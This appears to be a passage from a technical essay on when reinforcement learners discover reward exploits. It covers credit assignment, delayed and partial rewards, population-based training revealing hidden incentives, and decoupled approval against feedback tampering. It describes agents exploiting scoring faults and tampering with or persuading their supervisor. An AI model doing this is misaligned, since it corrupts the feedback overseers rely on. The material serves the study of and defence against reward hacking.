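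*Delightful Policy Gradient* (Osband, 2026) changes the update differently, weighting each action according to its advantage multiplied by how improbable it was. Rare successes keep almost their full weight, while rare failures lose most of theirs. Mei and Osband prove that, in the limiting case where failures lose all their weight, the time to leave a bad policy is logarithmic in the ratio of the favoured action's probability to the best action's. Their bound also divides by the total probability of all actions other than the favoured one. With only two actions, that total is the exploit's probability, p, so the bound still grows as the exploit becomes rarer.

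### Full returns and temporal-difference learning

The calculations so far credit each press with the full return, meaning the rewards that actually followed it. Full returns are unbiased, so over enough episodes they average to the right value, however the press led to the reward. They are also noisy because they reflect everything else that happened later in the game.

Temporal-difference learning, which DQN uses, relies on value estimates instead. After each step, it moves the estimate for the present situation a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the estimate for the next situation. This avoids most of the noise from later play, but it carries the effect of a reward back only one step per episode. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that if all estimates start at zero and the only reward comes at the end, the estimate i steps before the end receives its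 first update in episode i at the earliest. That update is α^(i+1) times the reward. With α at 0.1, the estimate for an action ten steps before the end first changes by a hundred-billionth of the reward.

They conclude that the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. But the theorem covers only the timing and size of the first update, and later updates can catch up. If the agent follows the same route every time, an estimate i steps back reaches about half its correct value after (i + 1)/α passes, or about 2,000 passes for a delay of 200 steps. In practice, the agent gets one pass through the exploit every 1/p episodes, and the game that follows rarely goes the same way twice.

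In the faulty game, one-step temporal-difference learning faces a worse problem, because nothing on the screen shows that a bonus is pending. The value estimate for a screen between the last press and the bonus averages over games with the exploit and games without it, so the presses that led there look no better than others. Full returns avoid this because they credit the bonus directly to the presses. If the screen did show a pending bonus, even a long delay would do little harm.

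Many algorithms blend the two methods with a parameter λ, where 0 means relying on the next estimate and 1 means using the full return. Arjona-Medina and colleagues show that a reward passed back k steps shrinks by a factor of (γλ)^k. With λ at 0.9 and no discounting (γ = 1), less than a billionth of it remains after 200 steps.

The same decay affects language models, whose actions are tokens, the pieces of text they write one at a time. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) examines proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient algorithm, on long chains of reasoning. The reward arrives at the last token and is multiplied by λ for each step back from there, so early tokens receive essentially none of it. At λ = 0.95, a token 200 places before the end would get 0.0035% of the reward. The paper recommends setting λ to 1 when training the value estimates, which removes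 the decay.

### Discarding or reusing a rare success

An on-policy learner plays some episodes, updates its policy and discards the episodes. If the exploit occurs once in a million episodes, the learner trains on that success briefly and then waits about a million episodes for the next one. A learner with replay stores past experience and trains on it repeatedly. Ten passes over one success raise the probability of the actions in it by about ten times as much as a single pass would, which shortens the period before the learner's average reward starts to rise.

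The ten passes repeat the irrelevant presses and the lucky noise as well, so they are not ten independent observations. Replay therefore cannot replace the (σ/B)² occurrences needed to tell cause from coincidence, but it can help produce them. A learner that gives too much credit to everything in a lucky episode will play that episode's opening more often, and if the opening contains the exploit, the learner will collect new bonuses.

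A memory that keeps only recent experience would still lose most rare successes. If an exploit occurred once in a million episodes, a memory of the last 10,000 would drop it long before it recurred. Arjona-Medina and colleagues added a "lessons replay buffer", which stores episodes with delayed rewards that their system had not seen before and samples those with the largest prediction errors most often. Such a buffer would keep an episode in which a fault suddenly added points to the score.

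### Early measurements of delay

RUDDER, the 2018 system they built that buffer for, tries to remove the delay. A recurrent network, which carries information forward from step to step, reads a whole episode and predicts the final return at every point. If the prediction jumps after an action, RUDDER immediately gives the learner a reward equal to the jump. In the faulty game, a well-trained predictor would jump at the last correct press, so the learner would no longer have to trace the bonus back through hundreds of later presses.

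Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward in this way leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An exploit that was optimal under the original reward therefore stays optimal, and becomes easier to learn. They also prove that under an ideal redistribution the expected future reward is zero at every step, so the learner only has to average immediate rewards. RUDDER can therefore reduce the problems caused by delay and by unrelated later rewards. But the predictor has to learn the connection between the presses and the bonus from the same noisy episodes, so the exploit still has to occur often enough for the predictor to detect that connection.

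One of RUDDER's test tasks resembles a short exploit with a delayed reward. An agent makes 20 moves on a grid. Moving up and then right at the start loses 50 points immediately and earns 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 and nothing more. The later moves are random and do not matter. An agent moving at random would find the right opening once in 16 episodes, so the main difficulty is crediting that opening for the later reward. Over 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER learned much faster than temporal-difference methods and several forms of reward shaping, which add extra rewards to guide the learner. The gap appeared to widen exponentially with the delay. The comparison on this task did not include full-return learning, but RUDDER beat it on two other tasks at every delay tested.

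RUDDER's advantage was smaller on 52 Atari games. It learned faster than a PPO baseline in 32 games and more slowly in 20, and finished with a higher score in 29 and a lower one in 23. It helped most in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Later methods simplified the idea. One, described in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), spreads the return evenly over every step of the episode, so the learner can find out which steps mattered only through repetition.

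*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark, isolates the same difficulty with two "umbrella" tasks, in which only the first decision matters and a long chain of confounding events follows. One task varies the length of the chain from 1 to 100 steps, and the other varies the number of irrelevant features the agent observes from 1 to 100. The score measures how much reward the agent loses over 1,000 episodes compared with the best policy. Because the first decision is a simple choice, any agent will try the right option often, so a failure points to credit assignment. A long chain can itself produce the noise in the formula above. If each of 100 later steps adds or subtracts one point at random, σ is 10.

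A related test in the suite requires the agent to remember one bit from the first step to the last. A recurrent agent performed well at lengths up to 30 steps and no better than chance beyond that. Osband and colleagues attribute this cutoff to the agent's training, which passed corrections back through only 30 steps. An agent could face a similar limit in learning an exploit whose later presses depend on remembering the first one.

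### Credit over long tasks since 2025

Training now covers far longer episodes than these tests did. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models. A single reasoning answer can run from about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens. When a model uses tools as an agent, an episode often has 10 to more than 100 turns and can exceed 100,000 tokens, with a single reward for success or failure at the end. Common methods, including those that score each attempt against other attempts at the same problem, give every token in the episode the same advantage. Zhang notes that one wrong tool call at turn 3 then receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. In a successful episode, an exploitative call would likewise receive the same credit as every other action.

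*Self-Credit* (2026) and *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) both address the problem of training a long series of decisions from one final reward. The second paper uses the known outcome of a finished episode to refine the estimated value of each step. It also criticises comparing every step with the average reward from the start of the task, because the chance of success changes as the agent makes progress.

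Crediting individual steps adds noise because each step has fewer comparable cases. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore mixes credit for the whole episode with credit for the individual step, in proportions that depend on how improbable the model's response was at that step. With models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, this method had the highest average success rates of those compared on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks, and WebShop, which simulates an online shop. If such methods need fewer successes to credit intended behaviour, they should also need fewer to credit exploits, but they do not shorten the wait for the first success.

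Zhang also proves a limit that bears on outside dependencies. Suppose a hidden coin flip determines which of two actions an agent takes, and the reward is always 1. The records then fit both a world where the first action is better and one where it is worse, because they never include what the other action would have earned under the same coin flip. No analysis of the text, actions and rewards can recover even the sign of the action's effect. Researchers can make a valid comparison if they can restore the exact state and try both actions from it.

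The agent in the faulty game avoids this problem even though it cannot see the scoring program. It draws each press at random with probabilities that depend only on the screen, so its choice carries no information about the hidden state beyond what the screen shows. The agent can therefore learn the average effect of the presses from repeated occurrences.

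## Why partial rewards make long exploits learnable

The 20-press sequence is practically unlearnable mainly because its first 19 presses earn no reward on their own. If the fault also gives a partial reward, meaning extra reward for completing only some of an exploit's steps, the learner can pick up the sequence piece by piece.

### Two ways to pay for 20 presses

Suppose one version of the faulty game gives 100 points for the complete sequence, and another gives five points for each correct press, provided that every earlier press was also correct. In both versions, the complete sequence earns 100 points and the ordinary score varies by about 100 points between episodes.

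In the first version, the bonus is as large as the noise, so the learner needs roughly one occurrence to learn from, but at a constant p that occurrence takes 1.1 trillion episodes. In the second version, a reward of five points is hard to detect against noise of 100. By the formula from the previous section, the learner needs (100/5)² = 400 occurrences of the correct first press. An untrained policy makes that press in a quarter of its episodes, so 400 occurrences take 1,600 episodes. Once the policy makes the first press reliably, it can learn the second in the same way. Learning all 20 presses takes about 20 × 1,600 = 32,000 episodes, about one 34-millionth of the number the first version needs.

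For a sequence of L presses with a total bonus of B, the two costs in episodes are roughly

all at the end: 4^L · (σ/B)²

spread over the presses: 4L³ · (σ/B)²

The number of episodes needed with partial rewards contains a factor of L³ because each press earns only B/L, which multiplies the occurrences needed by L², and there are L presses to learn. When the noise equals the bonus, 100 million episodes are enough to learn about 290 presses with partial rewards, compared with 13 without them. When the noise is ten times the bonus, they are enough for 62 compared with nine. But for sequences of two or three presses, spreading the bonus slows learning, because the smaller rewards are harder to detect than the whole sequence is to hit by luck. And when the noise is a hundred times the bonus, learning 20 presses takes 320 million episodes even with partial rewards, which is more than the 100 million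 available.

### The effective horizon

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) develops a general measure of this difference. Laidlaw and colleagues consider deterministic games, in which the same actions always have the same results. Each game lasts T steps, with A actions available at each step. They count how many timesteps, or single actions, a learner needs to have at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy.

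Exhaustive search sets the worst case. There are A^T possible sequences, and a learner that tries half of them in random order has at least an even chance of hitting the best one, at a cost of

T⌈A^T/2⌉ timesteps

where the brackets mean rounding up. For every algorithm there is some game in which it can do hardly any better. The proof imagines A^T games that each reward a different sequence, so that an episode without reward rules out only one of them. With 20 presses and four buttons, exhaustive search takes 550 billion episodes. Random pressing takes 762 billion for even odds, so a perfect record of every failed attempt would save only 28%.

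Most games are easier than this because random play after a good first move earns more, on average, than random play after a bad one. Laidlaw and colleagues built a simple algorithm, Greedy Over Random Policy (GORP), that relies on this difference. It has two settings, k and m. Here k is how many steps the algorithm searches ahead, rather than the length of the faulty sequence. GORP works as follows:

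1. At the first step of the game, list every possible sequence of the next k actions. There are A^k of them.
2. For each sequence, play m episodes. In each one, repeat the actions already settled for earlier steps, then play the sequence, then act at random until the end.
3. Average the returns of the m episodes for each sequence.
4. Settle on the first action of the sequence with the best average, move to the next step of the game, and start again.

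This takes T rounds, each with A^k·m episodes of T timesteps, so the total is T²·A^k·m. Since m equals A raised to the power log_A m, the search depth and the number of repetitions combine into a single exponent. Let m_k be the smallest m with which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time when it looks k steps ahead. If no m is large enough, m_k is infinite. The effective horizon is

H = min over k of (k + log_A m_k)

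and GORP's cost is T²·A^H timesteps. The exponent in the worst case is the full length of the game, T, while here it is H. Each extra unit of H multiplies the cost by A, just as each extra press does in an all-or-nothing sequence.

Laidlaw and colleagues also derived an upper bound for H that is easier to calculate. It holds if rewards are never negative and if the action that looks best after k steps of lookahead really is best:

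H_k ≤ k + max log_A( Q·V\* / Δ² ) + log_A( 6 ln(2T·A^k) )

Here H_k is k + log_A m_k. For k = 1, Q is the average return from taking an action and then playing randomly, V\* is the best return still possible, and Δ is the gap in average return between the best action and the next best. The maximum is over the situations that optimal play passes through. Q·V\* is an upper limit on the variance of the return, so the ratio inside the first logarithm is noise squared over signal squared, much like (σ/B)².

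### Four reward schemes

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the bound to four examples. In the first, exactly one sequence of T actions earns a reward of 1 and all others earn nothing. After a correct first action, random play completes the sequence with probability 1/A^(T−1), so Q and Δ both have that value, and V\* is 1. The ratio is therefore A^(T−1). Ignoring the small last term, the effective horizon H is about 1 + (T − 1) = T, the full length of the game.

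The second example gives a reward of 1 for every correct action. At the first step Q is at most 2, V\* is T and Δ is at least 1, so H is about 1 + log_A T. For 20 presses and four buttons that is 3.2. The true value of H is even lower if, as in the faulty game, no press after a wrong one earns a reward. Trying each button once is then enough to find the correct one at each step, so H is exactly 1 and GORP needs 20 × 4 = 80 episodes. This is far below the 32,000 episodes calculated above because this example has no other source of score.

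In the third example, the game records the same rewards but gives them all at the end. The effective horizon does not change. A player who makes five correct presses and then a mistake still finishes with five points, and one who makes six finishes with six. Without discounting, the return after each press is the same as when the rewards came immediately, and GORP's random play always continues to the end of the game, so it collects them. The delay adds little difficulty here because each correct press still adds to the final total. It would add more with discounting, or if unrelated events changed the score in the meantime. An older measure, the effective planning window, ignores rewards beyond a fixed number of steps, so by that measure this game is as hard as the worst case.

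The fourth example is the first 50 timesteps of a real game, Atari's Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. With three actions, the worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵ timesteps. The effective horizon is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of 50² × 3^10.2, or about 184 million timesteps. Both PPO and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million. The effective-horizon bound is therefore over a hundred times too high, compared with more than a billion billion times for the worst-case formula.

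Many exploits will fall between the first two examples and give a reward after every few steps. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower limit on the number of episodes needed in games that give a reward once every H steps, which have an effective horizon of at most H. For a game that consists only of the 20 presses, this limit gives the following minimum numbers of episodes, which hold for any algorithm in the least favourable version of the game.

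| Reward after every | Episodes needed, at least |
|---|---|
| press | 20 |
| 2 presses | 70 |
| 5 presses | 2,044 |
| 10 presses | 1.05 million |
| 20 presses | 550 billion |

The number of episodes needed to learn an exploit depends mainly on its longest stretch of presses without a reward. Random pressing produces a given run of ten presses about once in a million episodes. If one success were enough for the learner to repeat such a run reliably, it could learn a 950-press exploit that gave a reward after every ten presses in about 100 million episodes. That is less than half the average number of episodes random pressing would need to complete a 14-press exploit rewarded only at the end.

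The effective horizon, H, can be short even without partial rewards. In one small grid world, the agent earns a reward only for reaching a green square within 100 steps, yet H is below 1.64 because the agent can wander to the square by many different routes.

Partial rewards help a learner find an exploit only if they lie on the way to it, and rewards for other behavior can lead it away. Laidlaw and colleagues construct a game in which one sequence of T actions earns 1 at the end, while a different first action earns 3/4 immediately. Even if GORP looks ahead T − 1 steps, the correct first action has an average return of at most 1/2, because the last action is still random. GORP therefore takes the 3/4, and playing more episodes makes it more likely to do so. A similar problem arises in the faulty game if good ordinary play requires a different opening from the exploit.

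### Tests in 155 environments

GORP is much simpler than the algorithms engineers use, so the amount of experience it needs might not predict how much theirs need. To find out, Laidlaw and colleagues assembled 155 deterministic environments from 67 Atari games, 55 levels of the Procgen benchmark and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. They shortened some of the games and used a program to list every state that could occur, up to tens of millions per game, which let them compute the bounds. They trained PPO and DQN for five million timesteps on each environment.

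PPO found an optimal policy in 95 of the 155 environments, and DQN found one in 117. Across the environments PPO solved, the bound based on the effective horizon had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the number of timesteps PPO needed, where 1 would mean that both ranked the environments in the same order. The worst-case bound had a correlation of 0.24. It was typically off by a factor of 72 billion, compared with 31 for the effective horizon. Predictions of whether PPO would succeed at all were correct in 86% of environments using the effective horizon, compared with 63% using the worst-case bound and 61% when always predicting success.

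The fit is good partly because simple lookahead is often enough. In 104 of the environments, an agent plays optimally if it always picks the action that earns the most reward when followed by random play. PPO solved 80 of these 104, but only 15 of the other 51.

The evidence on partial rewards is weaker. Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 versions of the grid worlds with added rewards for progress and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. The correlation was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the older planning window had a higher correlation, 0.70. The worst-case bound can't predict any change, because it doesn't depend on the rewards.

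The theory has other limits. It covers only deterministic environments with a fixed set of actions. Calculating H also requires a complete table of the game, including any fault in it, so designers who had the table would already know about the exploit. The theory doesn't account for generalisation, in which a learner applies what worked in one situation to similar ones.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) removed the first of these limits by making the same 155 environments unpredictable, with a 25% chance at each step that the game repeats the previous action. GORP solved only 26 of them because it could no longer return to the same situation by repeating the same actions. Its successor, SQIRL, also explores at random, but trains a neural network to predict returns instead of averaging them separately for each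 situation. SQIRL solved 69, compared with 96 for PPO and 76 for DQN. It solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Laidlaw and colleagues had to tune SQIRL separately for each environment, and they present it as a tool for understanding the other algorithms.

For randomness in general, the definition of the effective horizon becomes

H̄ = min over k of (k + log_A(1/Δ_k²))

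where Δ_k is the smallest gap between the best action and the next best after k steps of lookahead, on a scale where the total reward lies between 0 and 1. For the all-or-nothing sequence of 20 presses, the gap is 4^(−19), and searching one step ahead gives a value of 39 instead of about 20. The exponent nearly doubles because the formula allows for noise that stays large however rare the exploit is.

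The theory behind SQIRL assumes that the network predicts well in situations like those it has sampled. The theory does not cover a learner that carries a skill from an easy task to a harder one it has never solved.

### Training on a task that never pays

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, studied that case with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model. The model was given a list of connections in a star-shaped graph and had to write the path from the centre to a given endpoint. The hard version had ten branches of ten nodes each. The model earned a reward only for a completely correct path, and at the start it never produced one.

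They tried four training methods on the hard graphs alone:

- Dr. GRPO, a plain policy-gradient method, compares each response with the average of five responses to the same question.
- VinePPO aims at better credit assignment. It lets the model continue several times from before and after each step of its reasoning, and credits the step with the change in the success rate.
- Progress Rewards are meant to supply denser reward. They measure each step in a similar way, but a different model, called the prover, writes the continuations.
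- Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning encourages diversity by training the model to get at least one of several attempts right.

All four methods ended with a success rate of zero on the hard graphs, even though Prakash and Buvanesh trained VinePPO and Progress Rewards for about five times as long as the other two. All four worked on small graphs with three branches of three nodes, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%. On those graphs, VinePPO needed fewer updates than the plain method.

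The plain method and VinePPO failed because they had no learning signal. If all five responses earn zero reward, each reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. VinePPO assigns credit to each step, but it calculates that credit from final successes, not partial rewards. If no continuation succeeds, the success rate is zero before and after every step, so every step gets zero credit.

A lack of successes doesn't fully explain the other two failures. Prakash and Buvanesh also tested Progress Rewards with provers that solved about 65% and 85% of the hard graphs. With these provers, about half or more of the steps received non-zero credit, but the model still failed and often repeated the same words or characters until it ran out of space. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the provers behaved too differently from the model in training. Best-of-N-aware fine-tuning was unstable and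 also failed on graphs with five branches of five nodes, which the plain method could learn.

Changing the tasks worked. When half of the training graphs had five branches of five nodes, plain Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard graphs too. Other easy graphs did not help. With two branches of five nodes, the model often learned to explore two branches and then commit to an answer, which rarely works on graphs with ten. With five branches of two nodes, it could look up the answer in the list, and it showed no sign of backtracking on harder graphs. In both cases the average training reward levelled off at about 0.5 because the model was solving only the easy half. Training on a mixture of all four kinds of graph also worked, so the researchers did not need to know in advance which easy task would help.

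Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that the useful graphs taught skills such as following a branch to its end, going back and trying the next one. The model then only has to search combinations of skills, which are far fewer than the possible token sequences. This explanation is supported by the first of the two provers, which trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes but solved about 65% of the hard ones without ever having earned a reward for them. But the study covers one puzzle and one small model, and the approach requires some initial success on the easier tasks.

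This confirms that better credit assignment cannot help with an exploit the learner has never sampled, but an easier exploit can help the learner sample it. Suppose a second fault in the game rewards the first ten of the 20 presses. The learner can expect to hit those ten within about a million episodes. Once it opens nearly every episode with them, it needs about another million to hit the other ten. The wait for the full sequence falls from 1.1 trillion episodes to about two million, plus whatever repetition the learner needs to learn each half. An easier exploit with a different opening would make the 20-press sequence rarer, much as the habit of checking only two branches did not help on graphs with ten. Training language models on a sequence of exploits tests this idea more directly.

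### Partial rewards that come from the scorer

The failed methods had to derive their partial credit from complete successes. A scoring program that rewards incomplete work can give partial credit without them. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports experiments with programming tasks that a language model had failed on every attempt. The researchers first rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. This reward got training started, but progress soon levelled off. When they switched to rewarding only programs that passed every test, the model explored for a while and then suddenly found the key strategy.

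Partial rewards can also help when the full behaviour is rare but does occur. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model initially produced a target output about 0.5% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward failed, while a denser reward raised the rate to nearly 50%. On a reasoning task, rewards that grew exponentially with each correct step raised the rate of fully correct answers above 90%. But a heavily penalised variant of the model never gave a fully correct answer under either scheme, even though its average partial reward rose to about 0.6.

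The clearest controlled comparison comes from artificial evolution. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment in which small self-copying programs mutated and competed for processing time. Programs earned extra time by performing logic functions, and the most complex function, EQU, earned the most. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler functions were also rewarded, but in none of 50 when only EQU was rewarded. The populations rewarded only for EQU tried more different programs on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million), so they did not fail for lack of chances.

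No single intermediate function was essential for evolving EQU. Lenski and colleagues also ran 360 populations in which one or two of the simpler functions went unrewarded, and 34% of these evolved EQU, compared with 46% when every function was rewarded. In the 23 populations that evolved EQU with every function rewarded, the first program to perform it differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but it typically relied on at least 28 instructions, many of which had evolved earlier for other functions. In three of these populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation one step before. Selection among whole programs differs from a policy-gradient update, but both can reach a long combination when some of its parts are already rewarded.

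### The evolved radio

Unlike these experiments, the one Bird and Layzell describe in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* involved an outside dependency. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal of its own. The hardware was ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. An evolutionary algorithm varied the connections and kept the designs that scored best on the physical board.

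At first, Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation. This failed because a random network of transistors is extremely unlikely to oscillate. Layzell then added a partial reward for the strength of the output, even if the output was just noise. Ten of 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1% of the target frequency.

Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably. They were apparently amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals stayed steady enough during each two-millisecond measurement to produce a good score. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial. Nothing in the circuits or the algorithm represented the computers, and the designers had not intended the circuits to use their signals.

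Other evolved circuits depended on nearby equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was attached, because it gave them an electrical path to ground. Some oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron nearby. Evolution in a simulation could have found these dependencies only if the programmers had included them, because a search can only exploit what its environment contains.

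Partial rewards probably allowed the radio to evolve. A radio receiver needs an amplifier, and Bird and Layzell explain the result by noting that the score, which rewarded output strength, favoured amplifiers even when their output was noise. The last step may then have been small. Boing Boing's *An experiment in self-evolving circuits spontaneously invented the radio* (2002) quotes Bird as saying that "probably one sudden key mutation" allowed the circuit to pick up radio frequencies. That would resemble the evolution of EQU, where a single mutation completed the function in 19 of the 23 populations. But Bird was guessing, and the paper doesn't describe any runs without the partial reward, as Lenski and colleagues' did, so it doesn't show whether radios would have evolved anyway.

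## Payoffs that training does not credit to the action

In almost every case so far, an exploit's reward arrived in the same episode as the exploit. Suppose instead that the faulty game adds the bonus to the next episode's score, and that the sequence is only three presses long. An untrained policy enters the sequence about 1.6 million times within the training budget, and each time raises the agent's total score over the run. But a policy-gradient learner that updates on each episode's own return will not learn the sequence.

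If the agent makes the right presses in episode 7, the bonus enters the return of episode 8, and the update credits it to whatever the agent pressed in episode 8. The agent samples those presses afresh from its policy, so they are no more likely to be right when the bonus arrives than in any other episode. On average, the bonus does not reinforce one button over another, so receiving it more often does not help the agent learn the right presses, though repetition does help when the payoff is delayed or noisy within an episode.

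The algorithm thus credits an action only with rewards that arrive before the episode ends. Engineers can shorten this period further. With a discount factor of zero, the algorithm counts only the reward of the current step.

### Two tests with a delayed gain

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether learners ignore gains outside the window. They studied systems that can change their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender can become more accurate by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict. They call an incentive to make such changes hidden if the learner would not learn to act on it more often than chance, even with unlimited training.

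Their reinforcement-learning test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action. The rewards are:

| | Cooperates now | Defects now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last step | 0 | ½ |
| Defected last step | −1 | −½ |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next step's reward by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −½. The discount factor is zero, so the designers want the agent to defect, and cooperation stands in for the exploit. The policy is a single probability of cooperating, which typically starts between 27% and 73%. The agent therefore tries both actions often, so if it fails to learn cooperation, the reason can't be that it rarely cooperates.

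In the supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero next time. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error and removes the first number's variance from the next one.

Learners trained in the ordinary way almost never pursued the delayed gain in either test. In the dilemma, the basic policy-gradient algorithm compares the two actions by their immediate rewards. Defecting earns half a point more whatever happened before, so on average every update makes defecting more likely.

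### How copying the best learners supplies the credit

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, including their parameters, and randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. This copying forms an outer loop around the ordinary updates. With large populations and short intervals, the learners now often pursued the delayed gain in both tests, although the rewards and the inner-loop algorithm had not changed.

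A thought experiment about stamp collecting shows how an outer loop can credit a payoff to an action when the inner update cannot. One hundred programs train in parallel, each rewarded every evening for the stamps it collected that day. The inner loop updates each program every 10 days, and every 50 days the outer loop replaces the 50 worst programs with copies of the 50 best. Suppose a program normally collects ten stamps a day, and writing to other collectors lowers that day's total by one but raises the next day's by three.

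1. The inner update credits each day's actions with that day's stamps. Writing letters appears to cost a stamp, so the update makes it less likely.
2. By chance, 30 programs still write letters every day, while the other 70 never do.
3. After 50 days, each letter writer has 597 stamps and each of the others has 500.
4. The best 50 programs include all 30 letter writers. Once the outer loop has copied them, the population contains 60.
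5. After another 50 days, the best 50 are all letter writers, and copying them fills the population.

No update connected a letter with the stamps it brought. The outer loop compared totals and copied whole programs, including any irrelevant habits the winners had. It could select for letter-writing only if some programs already wrote letters, so the sampling condition still applies. The inner loop also worked against this selection, making five updates between rounds of copying. If those updates erased the habit before the outer loop compared totals, there were no letter-writing programs left to copy. Whether such selection also favours programs that plan ahead is a separate question.

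In the experiments, the outer loop did not even need to add up rewards over time. It ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval, and cooperation appeared even when an interval was only one step long. The reason seems to be that a learner's reward depends partly on what it did on the previous step. If it cooperates with a constant probability q, its average reward is

q − q/2 − ½ = (q − 1)/2

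The first term comes from having cooperated on the previous step, and the second is the cost of cooperating now. The average rises with q, so learners that cooperate more tend to rank higher, even though each act of cooperation lowers that step's reward. A learner that switches to defecting gains only once. In a population of cooperators, it earns ½ on its first defection, so the outer loop copies it, but it earns −½ on the next step.

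Krueger and colleagues also replaced the copying with a second policy-gradient learner, which adjusted the parameters to raise the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one step. A longer interval is therefore enough to reveal the incentive, but the copying results show that it is not necessary.

### Why Q-learning sometimes cooperated

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, can make a similar mistake without an outer loop. The version tested kept an average of the rewards that followed each action and usually picked the action with the higher average. Its discount factor was zero, yet in 10 of 30 runs it learned to cooperate most of the time.

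The averages pool experience from different periods of training. When the agent mostly cooperates, its cooperative actions usually follow other cooperative actions and earn 0, and when it mostly defects, its defections usually follow other defections and earn −½. The pooled averages can therefore make cooperating look about as good as defecting, even though defecting would be better at any given step. In the cooperating runs, both averages stayed near −0.07. A policy-gradient learner avoids this problem because each update compares actions only under the current policy.

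To produce this failure, Krueger and colleagues had to fix the first state as cooperative and give the agent an invented memory of defecting and earning −½. Without this set-up, Q-learning always learned to defect. Once the agent had learned to cooperate, it kept cooperating in runs of 50,000 steps. In the faulty game, pooled averages could similarly link the three presses to the bonus they earn in the next episode, because when the agent makes those presses often, it also often collects a bonus from the previous episode.

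### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to remove the link between a learner's action and its own later payoff. They train several learners in as many copies of the environment and move each learner to the next copy after every step. If a learner cooperates, the benefit stays in the copy it has just left and goes to the learner that arrives there. Cooperating then raises a competitor's ranking instead of the learner's own.

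In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of only ten learners with copying after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learning agent came to cooperate most of the time. The method also assumes that the copies cannot affect one another.

It did not work well in a simulated news service, where showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and changed how often that type of reader came back. Over 20 trials, population-based training improved a recommender's accuracy faster, but also changed the readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Compared with ordinary training at the same accuracy, it caused less change below about 60% accuracy and more change above that. Some change was inevitable in this simulation, so the evidence for a revealed incentive is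 the extra change among the more accurate recommenders. This evidence is less clear-cut than the evidence from the two small tests.

### Feedback on an action the agent did not take

In these tests the window hid an incentive until something else revealed it. Other researchers deliberately cut the link between an action and its payoff to stop agents from learning to tamper with their feedback. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) starts from a supervisor who scores each action for its overall desirability, including its long-term effects. Because this score, called approval, already covers the future, the algorithm can use a discount factor of zero. A zero discount factor alone does not prevent tampering, since an action that immediately corrupts the score still gets credit for the higher reading.

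Their solution is to sample two actions independently from the same policy at every step. The agent carries out one of them, a, and the supervisor scores the other, k. The update changes only the probability of k:

θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s)

Here d is the score the agent receives, after any corruption, and α is the step size. Suppose the correct score is 1 for an honest action and 0 for a tampering action, but carrying out the tampering action adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. If the agent receives scores for the actions it carries out, the honest action scores 1 and tampering scores 10. Now suppose the agent samples the action it carries out separately from the action the supervisor scores, with a 50% probability of tampering in each sample. It then tampers half the time whichever action is being scored, so both scores rise by 5 on average, to 6 for the honest action and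 5 for tampering, and the update favours the honest action.

Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would be without corruption. The proof assumes that tampering shifts the scores of all actions by the same amount. It fails if an action raises only its own score, for instance by persuading the supervisor that this particular action was a good idea. The proof also assumes accurate approval.

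Separate sampling is not enough for Q-learning, because pooling experience over time again links the action taken to the action scored. In periods when the policy favours tampering, the agent is more likely both to tamper and to receive a score for tampering. Uesato and colleagues correct for this by giving more weight to actions the policy rarely selects for scoring. In 100 runs of the two-action example, the corrected method favoured the honest action at least 80% of the time in 98 runs. The same was true of 15 runs without the correction and no runs without separate sampling.

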